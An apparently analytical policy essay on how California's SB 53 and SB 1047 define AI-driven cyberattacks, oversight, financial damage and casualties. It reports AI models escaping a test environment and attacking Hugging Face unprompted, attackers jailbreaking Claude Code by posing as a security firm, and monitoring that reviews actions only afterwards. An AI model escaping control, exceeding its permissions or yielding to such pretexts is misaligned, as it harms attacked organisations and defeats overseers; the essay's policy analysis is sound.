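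This situation is common. OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 that it monitored its own staff's use of its coding models "asynchronously", so reviewers might see an action only after the model had taken it. The company acknowledged that such monitoring "does not protect against harm". If a model used inside OpenAI had completed an attack before anyone read the log, the reviewers would not have had informed control.

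Informed control seems the best reading, but a developer would find it hard to apply. The developer's records may show when a user typed an instruction and how long the model worked between instructions, but they don't show whether the user read or understood the output. If the user ran a downloaded model on his own computers, the developer may have no records at all. Under this reading, the duty to report an attack would depend on how closely the user was paying attention, which the developer might never find out. The same problem arises in New York and Illinois, which share the condition.

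### Two real cases

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. For example, they approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it and decided which data to take.

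Share of the work is a poor test of meaningful oversight. A court that used it might find none here, because people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work. A manager who approves a payment does almost none of the work, but no money moves without the approval. The spies' decisions were just as important. If they understood what they were approving, they had informed control, and the campaign would not meet SB 53's autonomy condition. It would probably have met the one in SB 1047's crime clause, since a handful of decisions in a long operation counts as "limited" oversight.

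The evasion clause would not have covered the attack either, because Claude did what the spies asked. They got around its safety training by falsely telling it that it was working for a security company on defensive tests. The case is only an illustration, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests losses near $1 billion. But it was the best-known example of an AI-run cyberattack at the time, and the cyberattack clause would probably have excluded it however much damage it did.

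In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though no one had told them to attack it. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, the models had broken out of a test environment and reportedly operated independently for days. They probably meet the autonomy condition, unless the power to switch them off counts as oversight.

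### How developers' frameworks treat human oversight

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53, rates models by what they can do, regardless of whether a person supervises them. A model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real attacks.

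OpenAI's cybersecurity work had concentrated on the attacks that SB 53's clause leaves out. The company wrote in the same report that it had focused mainly on misuse by people, which it considered the most immediate and important risk at this level of capability. To stop human attackers from getting help, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and checked the identity of users who often sought advanced hacking help.

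Autonomy matters at the framework's top level, "Critical". According to Nolan, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help. It can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no further human guidance. OpenAI therefore treats a model as autonomous even if a person gave it the goal. This matches the most natural reading of SB 53 when a person sets a goal and leaves.

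Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the framework lists cyberattacks and loss of control as separate risks, alongside biological and nuclear threats. Gallagher wrote about the framework in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises. She argues that it is much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, and writes that it sets out levels of risk but does not commit the company to particular safeguards at each level.

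A framework that covers directed attacks could partly make up for the narrow clause, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. But SB 53 requires frameworks only for catastrophic risks, so a developer could argue that any promises about directed attacks are voluntary and unenforceable. A developer can also remove a promise if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, under the terms the committee describes.

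### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about compliance with SB 53 concerned a similar question, whether hacking ability alone makes a model dangerous enough or whether the model must also be able to work independently. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as its first with High cybersecurity capability, as a precaution because it could not rule out that level of capability. The model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In one test, it succeeded in 80 percent of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

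The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework required safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

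OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. But it acknowledged it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

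In response, The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently, so the company could not be sure the new one lacked that ability. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

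In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Calvin and added what is probably the best argument against OpenAI. The company had rated the model's hacking ability High because it could not rule that rating out. He argued that it should likewise have assumed high autonomy until it had a test that could rule that out. If he is right, OpenAI was required to have the safeguards even if it read the framework correctly.

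Outside tests of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy gave mixed results. *Model Evaluation*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that the model completed none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. It often made a promising start but could not keep its reasoning coherent across stages or adapt when an assumption proved wrong. These findings support OpenAI's position. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation watched the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours, according to OpenAI's own report. That evidence makes it hard to call the model incapable of long independent work, though making progress for many hours is easier than completing an attack.

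OpenAI's reading of its framework resembles SB 53's cyberattack clause, since under both, hacking ability is less of a concern if a model does not act alone. The resemblance doesn't help the company much, because SB 53 required OpenAI to follow the framework it had published, even where that framework was stricter than the law's own definition. OpenAI's reading also relies on long-range autonomy, which is an ability of the model, whereas the law's autonomy condition depends on what people did during a particular attack. A highly autonomous model may not meet the condition if people supervise it closely, while a weak model that runs overnight with nobody watching can.

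Nolan reported that the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July after the Hugging Face intrusion. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI had rated one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. If that model could work independently for days, the safeguards were required even under the narrower reading that OpenAI had defended in February.

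## How financial damage is counted

An attack can meet every condition described so far and still fall outside both California texts because it did not cost enough. SB 1047 required "at least" $500 million of "damage", while SB 53 requires "more than" $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". A cyberattack causes many sorts of loss, from wiped computers and ransom payments to idle factories and falling share prices, and the two texts do not clearly count the same ones. For many attacks, which losses count matters more than whether the threshold is $500 million or $1 billion.

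### Property, damage and lost income

California's SB 1047 did not define "damage". Its clause on crimes committed by a model set a threshold of $500 million in "damage", and it also used a narrower phrase, covering conduct that results in "property damage, or property loss", among other things. Courts usually assume that legislators who use different terms mean different things, so "damage" probably included more than harm to property, most obviously lost income.

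A developer could have responded, citing federal law, that SB 1047 would have required $500 million worth of impaired systems. The CFAA defines damage narrowly, as impaired data or systems, and separates it from "loss", which covers costs such as restoring a system and revenue lost while it was down. This seems the weaker reading, because the clause was about critical infrastructure, and when a power grid fails, most of the cost falls on people whose own computers are fine.

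The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines "property" more specifically, as "tangible or intangible property". Servers that no longer start are tangible property. A customer database or a set of engineering designs is intangible property, so wiping it should count if someone can put a price on it. Money is also property, and a company that pays a ransom loses it.

Income that a company never received is harder to classify. A car factory that an attack shuts down for a month still has its machines, and it never built the cars it would have sold, so it has arguably lost nothing it owned. On this reading, SB 53 leaves out lost revenue, which is often the largest cost of an attack.

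There are decent arguments for counting purely financial loss. Under SB 53, a fall in the value of equity (shares in a company) is not damage to or loss of property. That exclusion would be unnecessary if "property" covered only things like servers and data. Because legislators excluded only this type of financial loss, they may have meant to include others. Courts must also construe the act "liberally" in line with its purposes.

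However, legislators may have added the exclusion only to remove doubt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it in September 2025 among the exemptions added to satisfy the bill's opponents, and companies often ask for an exemption to be certain of a point they would probably have won anyway. A share also differs from next month's sales because somebody already owns it, so a court could accept that shares needed an exclusion and still hold that future sales were never property. That reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, though a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

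Signed contracts are an intermediate case. A company that loses one because of an attack may have lost a legal right to be paid, which is a kind of intangible property, unlike sales it only hoped to make.

The July 2025 draft instead said "damage to rights in money or property". This wording suited the contract case well, because a right to be paid is a right in money. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded no exclusion for share prices at that stage. The draft would also have required developers to report any loss of control of a model that damaged rights in money or property, with no minimum amount. Under the signed act, a loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, and purely financial harm is itself a reason to report only if it exceeds $1 billion.

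### One attack, five totals

Suppose a model working on its own attacks a company that runs fuel pipelines across California, and the attack meets all the other conditions of both texts. The company spends $400 million replacing ruined systems and restoring data, and pays a $60 million ransom. While the pipelines are shut, it loses $700 million in revenue but saves $300 million in running costs, so its lost profit is $400 million. The total value of its shares falls by $900 million.

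| Losses counted | Total | SB 1047 (at least $500 million) | SB 53 (more than $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined systems and restoration | $400 million | Not reached | Not reached |
| Systems, restoration and ransom | $460 million | Not reached | Not reached |
| Systems, restoration, ransom and lost profit | $860 million | Reached | Not reached |
| Systems, restoration, ransom and lost revenue | $1.16 billion | Reached | Reached |
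| All of these and the fall in share value | $2.06 billion | Reached | Reached, but only because of the other losses, since share value does not count |

Whether an attack meets the threshold in either text depends on how lost income is counted. An attack that closed California's fuel pipelines would miss even the lower threshold if lost income does not count, but would pass both if all of it does. Between these extremes, the result depends on whether lost income means revenue or profit, which neither text specifies. Lost profit better measures how much worse off the company is, because the company never had to spend the $300 million.

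SB 1047 had no exclusion for equity, so someone could have argued for adding the $900 million fall in share value, but most of that would have been double counting. Investors mark a company down partly because it has lost revenue and must replace systems, and those losses are already in the total. Share prices also move for unrelated reasons and often recover. SB 53 excludes equity, which is a clear improvement. Under the July draft, by contrast, the fall in share value could have put the attack over $1 billion without any lost revenue, since $400 million, $60 million and $900 million add up to $1.36 billion.

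Even the $400 million is uncertain. After an attack, companies tend to buy better security than they had before, and that part of the spending is for an improvement, not damage. The losses of the airports and filling stations that ran out of fuel could also count, if they are the kind of loss the texts cover, because neither text limits the damage to the company that the model attacked.

### Four real attacks

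Unlike the invented attack, real attacks rarely have known costs. The fullest public list of cost estimates is by Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) gathered 93 published estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 and chose one figure for each event. He calls the process imperfect and subjective, and acknowledges that some of his sources are popular articles that copy one another.

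Three of the attacks below are in his list. The fourth, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, is from a report by the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates the severity of cyber events. None of the four was carried out by a frontier model, so they test only the money element. The last column gives the share of each loss that would have to be property damage, narrowly defined, for the attack to exceed SB 53's threshold. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, because SB 53's threshold is not.

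| Attack | Estimated loss | Source and date of the estimate | Range | Property share needed to pass $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | The White House, as published in 2018 | $3 billion to $57 billion | More than 10 percent |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, in May 2017 | No competing estimate | More than 25 percent |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.6 billion | A forecast by its owner, UnitedHealth, in April 2024 | $1.35 billion to $1.6 billion | More than 62 percent |
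| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion, about $2.5 billion | Cyber Monitoring Centre, in October 2025 | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion | More than 40 percent |

If every economic loss counts, all four exceed both thresholds, even at the low end of their ranges. Under a narrower definition of damage, the result depends on which losses make up each total.

NotPetya was malware that spread through at least 65 countries. Johansmeyer notes that the White House figure became the standard one partly because popular media repeated it. The extremes of the range come from one academic paper, and he sets them aside as outliers. The $8 billion figure he keeps as the low end was his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. Still, NotPetya probably passes SB 53's threshold on any reading, because it destroyed data on a very large number of machines and only a tenth of the White House figure would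 have to be property damage.

The case of the WannaCry ransomware is less certain. Cyence's figure, which appeared within days of the attack, was an estimate of what losses could reach. The other sources in Johansmeyer's list give the same number, so they add little independent support. A quarter of that amount might have been property damage, but the published total has no breakdown that would show whether it was.

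Change Healthcare processes medical payments in the United States. Its owner's $1.6 billion forecast of losses from the cyberattack covered only the owner's costs, not those of the hospitals and pharmacies that went unpaid, and the eventual bill was higher. Nearly two thirds of the $1.6 billion would have to be property damage to meet the threshold, so it is doubtful at best that the attack would qualify unless lost business counts.

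The Jaguar Land Rover case is the most instructive because the Cyber Monitoring Centre published the most about its estimate. The attack in late August 2025 stopped the company's production lines for several weeks. The Centre modelled the effect on the company, its suppliers and its dealers, and found that more than 5,000 British organisations had lost money. Hallam's *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (2025) put the total at around $2.5 billion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the Centre's analysts add up costs such as business and supply chain interruption, incident response and rebuilding computer systems. They also count extortion payments, but not regulatory fines or apology payments, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025).

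The Cyber Monitoring Centre attributed the "vast majority" of the loss to cars and parts that the company and its suppliers could not produce, so damaged property must account for less than 40 percent. If lost production does not count, an attack that appears to be the most expensive in British history would probably fall below SB 53's threshold, and might well fall below a $500 million threshold too. A drafter who wants the threshold to cover such attacks has to write "economic loss" or list business interruption by name.

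### Who does the sum, and when

SB 53 doesn't specify who should estimate the damage or how, so the developer has to decide for itself whether an attack's damage has passed $1 billion. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but good estimates take longer. The Cyber Monitoring Centre published its estimate for the Jaguar Land Rover attack in the eighth week after the attack, and warned that the total depended heavily on when production would fully recover. The source that Johansmeyer cites for the White House's NotPetya figure appeared 14 months after that attack.

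A developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a reportable incident until someone calculates total losses above $1 billion. That would make the 15-day reporting deadline nearly meaningless for financial harm. New York's rule works better when losses are still growing, because the reporting period starts once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

Another possible answer is the British one, which places events in wide bands instead of comparing them with a single line. The Centre's technical committee, chaired by the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has 30 days to assess an event, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover was rated Category 3, which runs from £1 billion to £5 billion, according to the NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic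 impact* (2025). The Centre's whole estimated range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion fits inside that band, so the uncertainty did not affect the rating. An independent committee also has less reason than a developer to produce a low estimate.

### Adding up several attacks

The attacks discussed so far have each been a single event. SB 1047 also covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", so Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* summarised its threshold as $500 million in damages "from related incidents". The July 2025 draft of SB 53 referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the signed act refers only to "a single incident".

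The model in the pipeline example could instead spend a month attacking three companies, all on the same instruction. Each company would then suffer a third of the losses, or about $387 million if lost revenue counts. Under SB 1047, the three attacks would count as a series, with combined losses of $1.16 billion. The July draft would very likely have given the same total, because lawyers would call three similar attacks for one purpose a scheme or course of conduct. Under SB 53, if each attack is a separate incident, none reaches even half the threshold.

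Whether each is its own incident is open to argument. SB 53 refers to a single incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of several listed things, which include "engaging in conduct". The incident is therefore something the model does, not something that happens to a victim, so one long operation against three companies could be one incident. This argument works well for malware like NotPetya, which spread from machine to machine after its release, because hardly anyone would describe that as thousands of incidents. It works less well for three separate break-ins. Legislators removed wording that covered linked attacks, and a court would probably infer that a scheme made up of several incidents no longer counts as one.

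SB 1047's rule had the opposite weakness, because it did not limit what counted as a "series". If two unconnected gangs had used the same model to attack two power companies a year apart, a prosecutor could have called the attacks a series, and the developer could have replied that they had only its model in common. An aggregation rule needs to specify what links the attacks, which might be a common instruction, a common flaw in the victims' software, or use of the same model within a fixed period such as 90 days. The last of these would be the easiest to apply, but it would also include the most unrelated crime.

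This element affects many attacks, since even very expensive ones usually fall well below both thresholds. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) studied the 100 largest cyber incidents of the previous five years and found $18 billion in reported losses, an average of $180 million each. One attack of that size would reach neither threshold, but three together would pass $500 million and six would pass $1 billion.

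The rule also affects what developers have to assess in advance. Suppose a company foresees that copies of its model, acting alone, might carry out a thousand extortions in a year, each causing $5 million in damage. The total would be $5 billion, but the company could leave these extortions out of its catastrophic-risk assessment because no single one comes near $1 billion. If AI makes attacks cheap, many medium-sized attacks are a likely result, arguably likelier than one enormous attack.

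### How often losses reach these levels

Johansmeyer's list also gives a rough idea of how often such costly events occur. It includes events that had a significant number of victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Of the 24 since 1998, 22 cost $1 billion or more. But 14 of the 24 date from 1998 to 2004, the years of email worms such as ILOVEYOU and MyDoom, and those years account for 82 percent of the total loss. Many of the largest early figures come from one firm, Mi2g, whose critics accused it of exaggerating the danger.

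The later record is a better guide to the present. The list has seven events from 2009 to 2024. One of them, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, came from a faulty software update rather than an attack. Of the other six, NotPetya, WannaCry and Change Healthcare clearly cost more than $1 billion when they happened.

That count leaves out attacks on one company, however large. The Loop's *Surprising stats*, an earlier article on the same catalogue, puts the loss from the 2017 attack on the credit agency Equifax at $1.4 billion and excludes it for that reason. Johansmeyer (2026) defends excluding Equifax and Jaguar Land Rover in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, a set of slides from January, arguing that an attack with a single victim need not have the wide secondary effects of one with many. This is hard to accept for Jaguar Land Rover, because the Cyber Monitoring Centre found that the attack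 affected 5,000 other organisations.

Adding Equifax and Jaguar Land Rover brings the total to at least five attacks above $1 billion in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, or about one every three and a half years. This assumes, generously, that all economic loss counts. If only property damage counts, NotPetya may be the only clear case. Nobody seems to have a comparable count for SB 1047's $500 million threshold. Johansmeyer did not go below $800 million because smaller events get too little publicity to leave usable data.

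The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* counts four qualifying events since May 2023, including the CrowdStrike outage, and describes cyber catastrophes as smaller but seemingly more frequent. Four events are weak evidence of a trend, and such events are still less frequent than in the early 2000s. In Britain, the Cyber Monitoring Centre considers events costing more than £100 million that affect several organisations, according to SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*. RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre* reports that it completed two assessments in 2025, its first year.

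These sums are modest compared with the losses from other disasters. Johansmeyer's 24 events cost about $350 billion in total, only a little more than the $320 billion he gives for natural disasters in 2024 alone. He concludes that economies can absorb cyberattacks of the kind seen so far. A $1 billion loss is rare and serious for the companies involved, but on this evidence it is not a catastrophe for a country the size of the United States.

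### Inflation and the exact wording

From January 2026, SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million damage threshold every year in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100, though experts struggle to estimate damage even to the nearest $100 million. Adjusting for inflation was still sensible, because without it a threshold falls a little every year in real terms, as SB 53's does.

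At 3 percent inflation, SB 1047's figure would have risen to about $672 million after ten years, while SB 53's $1 billion would by then buy what $744 million buys now. SB 1047's figure would reach $1 billion after about 23 years. On Johansmeyer's adjustment, the $4 billion that WannaCry cost in 2017 was equivalent to $5.2 billion only eight years later.

Those who think $1 billion is too high may welcome the drift, since it slowly brings more attacks under the law. But nobody chose it, and correcting it would take a new statute because the Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the threshold. The department must consider in that review whether outsiders can verify that a definition applies, and the money threshold would benefit from the same test.

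The choice between "at least $1 billion" and "more than $1 billion" can also affect which attacks count, because published estimates sometimes come to exactly $1 billion even though real losses do not. Johansmeyer puts five attacks at exactly that figure, before adjusting for inflation. The two recent ones are the 2023 thefts of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit and the 2024 attack on CDK, which supplies software to car dealers. All five would count under "at least $1 billion" but not under "more than $1 billion". The choice of estimate matters far more than the wording for MOVEit, where published estimates run from $1 billion to $15.8 billion.

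### Where the figures came from

No published document explains why the thresholds are $500 million in SB 1047 and $1 billion in SB 53. SB 1047's findings mention weapons with "cyber-offensive capabilities" but not money. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page in support of the bill, describes its subject as models capable of "extraordinary harms" and gives the $500 million figure without explaining it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest to giving a reason for SB 53's figure when it wrote, in one sentence of its July 2025 analysis, that with a threshold this high, "only the most dire situations are captured".

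That explains why the figure is high, but it would justify $700 million or $3 billion equally well. Johansmeyer acknowledges that his own cutoff is "seemingly arbitrary". He considered $1 billion because it was round and intuitively meaningful, then chose $800 million because it gave him two more events to study. The legislators may also have wanted a round number that sounded large. There would be nothing wrong with that, but it wouldn't give other governments a reason to adopt the same number.

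### Figures used by other bodies

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) is a February 2026 bill, separate from the state's SB 315, which became law. As introduced, it defines critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". Two AI developers also put numbers on the harm they aim to prevent, OpenAI in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its August 2025 Risk Management Framework.

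| Source | Money | People | Purpose of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as signed | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Defines the risks that developers must assess and report |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Illinois SB 3444, as introduced | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in property | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | Defines the harms for which a developer can escape liability |
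| xAI's framework | More than $1 billion in damages | More than 100 deaths | Picks out the kinds of misuse that xAI concentrates on |
| OpenAI's framework | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Defines the "severe harm" that OpenAI aims to prevent |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre, Category 5 | More than £5 billion | More than 136,000 organisations affected | Marks the top of a severity scale |

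Besides SB 53 as signed, three of the sources use a $1 billion threshold, usually with a casualty threshold of 100 people. As with the state laws, this looks more like borrowing than independent agreement. xAI's version resembles SB 1047 in that its treatment of cyberattacks focuses on terrorism against critical infrastructure.

SB 3444 uses the $1 billion threshold to protect developers from liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol, would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. This protection applies only to critical harms. If a model acting alone committed a crime that did $900 million of damage, the victims could sue the developer under ordinary law. If the damage came to $1.1 billion, the developer could claim the protection. A higher threshold would therefore make SB 3444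 stricter towards developers, though it would make SB 53 more lenient, so whether $1 billion is high or low depends on its legal effect.

OpenAI's figure is at least a hundred times the $1 billion that most of the others use. No event on Johansmeyer's list reaches it. The most expensive, the SoBig worm of 2003, cost an estimated $73 billion in 2025 dollars. A company that planned only for harm on OpenAI's scale could disregard every cyberattack on the list, but SB 53 requires large developers to cover risks at the $1 billion level too, however they define severe harm.

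Some scenarios do project losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. A 2015 study commissioned by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated that a cyberattack blacking out the northeastern United States would cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Another, in 2023, estimated that an attack on the global financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer doubts these estimates because they extrapolate so far from a limited record of past attacks. However, that record covers attacks by people and ends in 2024, so it offers little evidence about what frontier models could do on their own.

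## How deaths and injuries are counted

An attack on hospitals could kill many people but cost far less than $1 billion. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, estimates that an average American hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue during a ransomware attack, before legal and investigation costs. At that rate, an attack on 100 hospitals at once would cost them $150 million in revenue. Both California texts can still cover such an attack through their casualty thresholds.

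In the March 2024 version of SB 1047, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, the words "mass casualties" appeared only in the clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cyberattack clause had only the $500 million damage threshold. A cyberattack that killed 200 patients and did $50 million of damage could have counted only under the catch-all for "other comparably severe threats". Legislators had closed this gap by August. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* lists mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million threshold for attacks on critical infrastructure.

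SB 1047 never defined "mass casualties". A casualty is usually anyone killed or injured, but many people use the word to mean deaths, and "mass" could mean 10 people or 1,000. Emergency planners call an event a mass casualty incident when it produces more patients than local services can treat. By that definition, an attack that disabled a city's hospitals would reach the threshold with fewer victims than a bomb would, because the city could treat fewer patients. Vague wording keeps companies from planning around an exact number, but developers would have needed to know roughly where the threshold was to comply with the bill's ban on release.

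SB 53's casualty threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured in July 2025, and more than 50 by September. The lower threshold made the bill broader, unlike most of that summer's amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the new threshold as "more than 50 deaths", which is misleading because the bill counts serious injuries and deaths equally.

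On the natural reading, deaths and injuries can be added together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would reach the casualty threshold. Casualties and monetary damage cannot be combined, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would reach neither threshold. All the victims must also come from a single incident.

### What counts as a serious injury

SB 53 does not define "serious injury". The September text used that term for the threshold, "bodily injury" for some of the incidents that developers must report, and "serious physical injury" for the emergencies that require an alert within 24 hours. If a court assumed that each term had its own meaning, "serious injury" might include psychiatric harm, because it lacks the word "physical". That could matter a great deal for cyberattacks, because a model that published the therapy notes of thousands of patients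 might cause serious psychiatric harm to more than 50 of them without affecting anyone's medical care. A developer would reply that the terms differ only because the drafting was loose, which is quite possible.

Definitions of serious injury from other fields don't fit cyberattacks well. The Federal Highway Administration's national definition for road crashes is a list of wounds, starting with severe cuts that expose the tissue underneath. It is little help in classifying the harm to a patient whose cancer spreads because an attack delayed a scan.

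The number of people counted as injured in the 2024 attack on Synnovis depends heavily on how injury is defined. Synnovis runs blood tests and other laboratory services for hospitals and family doctors in London. A Russian gang attacked it with ransomware in early June, and two hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025). By January 2025, the count was at least two patients with severe harm (long-term or permanent damage), at least 11 with moderate harm and more than 120 with low harm. By June 2025, the total had reached 170, according to Newswav's *Cyber attack on hospitals ‘contributed to patient death’*.

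One patient also died. The attack's known toll under SB 53's test is about three people if only severe harm is "serious", and about 14 if moderate harm counts too. It would pass 50 only if low harm counted, which no sensible reading of "serious" includes. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Digital Health, thought the January figures were probably "the tip of the iceberg".

### Deaths from delayed care

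Cyberattacks rarely kill anyone directly. An AI model could in principle cause two trains to collide, and investigators could then count the deaths. More often, people would die because a hospital, an ambulance service or a power company could not do its job, and many of those who died would already have been ill.

The Synnovis death was of this kind. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reported that King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust reviewed the patient's care and found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result". The trust confirmed this about a year after the attack, and Claims Journal (2025) described it as the first known case in which health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death. SB 53 requires only a material contribution, which suits such cases fairly well, but someone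 still has to decide whether the wait made a real difference to a patient who had other problems.

Most hospitals never publish such a review, so the best evidence is statistical. The final version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), links a database of ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The earlier manuscript counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Neprash did not assume the attacks would harm patients. She told Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy podcast, that a lot of American medical care does nothing to improve health, so getting slightly less of it might not have harmed patients.

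The economists compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients whom the same hospital had admitted and discharged in the previous five weeks. Because people still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left, they made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state that the attack had not hit, and measured how much larger the gap was at the attacked hospitals. As a check, they repeated the analysis using hospitals that were themselves attacked at least five weeks later.

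Normally about 3.7 percent of the patients in the sample died in hospital. Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the rate by 1.27 percentage points in the main comparison and 1.40 in the check, a relative increase of 34 to 38 percent. The main comparison covers about 278,000 admissions, but the range of plausible values for the increase is still wide, at roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. Without the two largest attacks, the increase in the main comparison falls to 1.15 points and is no longer statistically significant, though the increase in the check still is.

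In the earlier manuscript, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Perhaps some of the patients who died in hospital would otherwise have been discharged and died soon afterwards. A court could still count a death that came a few weeks early, but it is a smaller harm than most people imagine when they read "more than 50 people".

The study may also miss deaths outside the attacked hospitals. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to the American Hospital Association. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals, but that result doesn't cover people who spent longer in an ambulance.

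### Has any attack reached 50?

No known cyberattack has crossed SB 53's casualty threshold. An earlier version of the hospital study estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, according to Paubox, an email security company. That is less than one death per attack, and the total for all six years is about the number SB 53 requires from a single incident.

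The largest attack in the study hit 22 hospitals. If the deaths were spread evenly across all 163 hospitals, that attack would account for six to nine deaths. The estimate leaves out younger patients, Medicare patients with private plans and everyone who was injured but survived, so the true number of victims was surely higher. To pass 50, it would have to be about six to nine times the estimate. Nobody has shown that it was, but it can't be ruled out, particularly if "serious injury" is defined broadly.

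If an attack raised the death rate among Medicare patients already in hospital by 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, it would have to hit hospitals with about 3,600 to 4,000 of these patients to cause 51 extra deaths. The average attacked hospital admits only about 3,300 Medicare patients in a year. An attack on one hospital, or even one large chain, would therefore probably cause fewer than 51 extra deaths, but an attack on a company that supplies electronic records to hundreds of hospitals might reach that number.

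### Deaths without names

Suppose a model acting alone disables that supplier while 10,000 older patients are in hospital. The study's main estimate implies about 127 extra deaths. But around 500 of these patients would die in total, most from the illnesses they were admitted for, and no one could tell from the statistics which deaths the attack had caused.

A court could consider each patient's death separately. The usual test in civil cases would be whether the attack more likely than not caused the death. On these figures, the attack would account for only about one death in four, so each death would more likely than not have happened without it. The true share is probably even lower, because patients who are still in hospital when an attack begins have a higher risk of dying anyway. Unless medical records linked particular deaths to the attack, the court would count none, even though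 the attack had probably killed more than 100 people.

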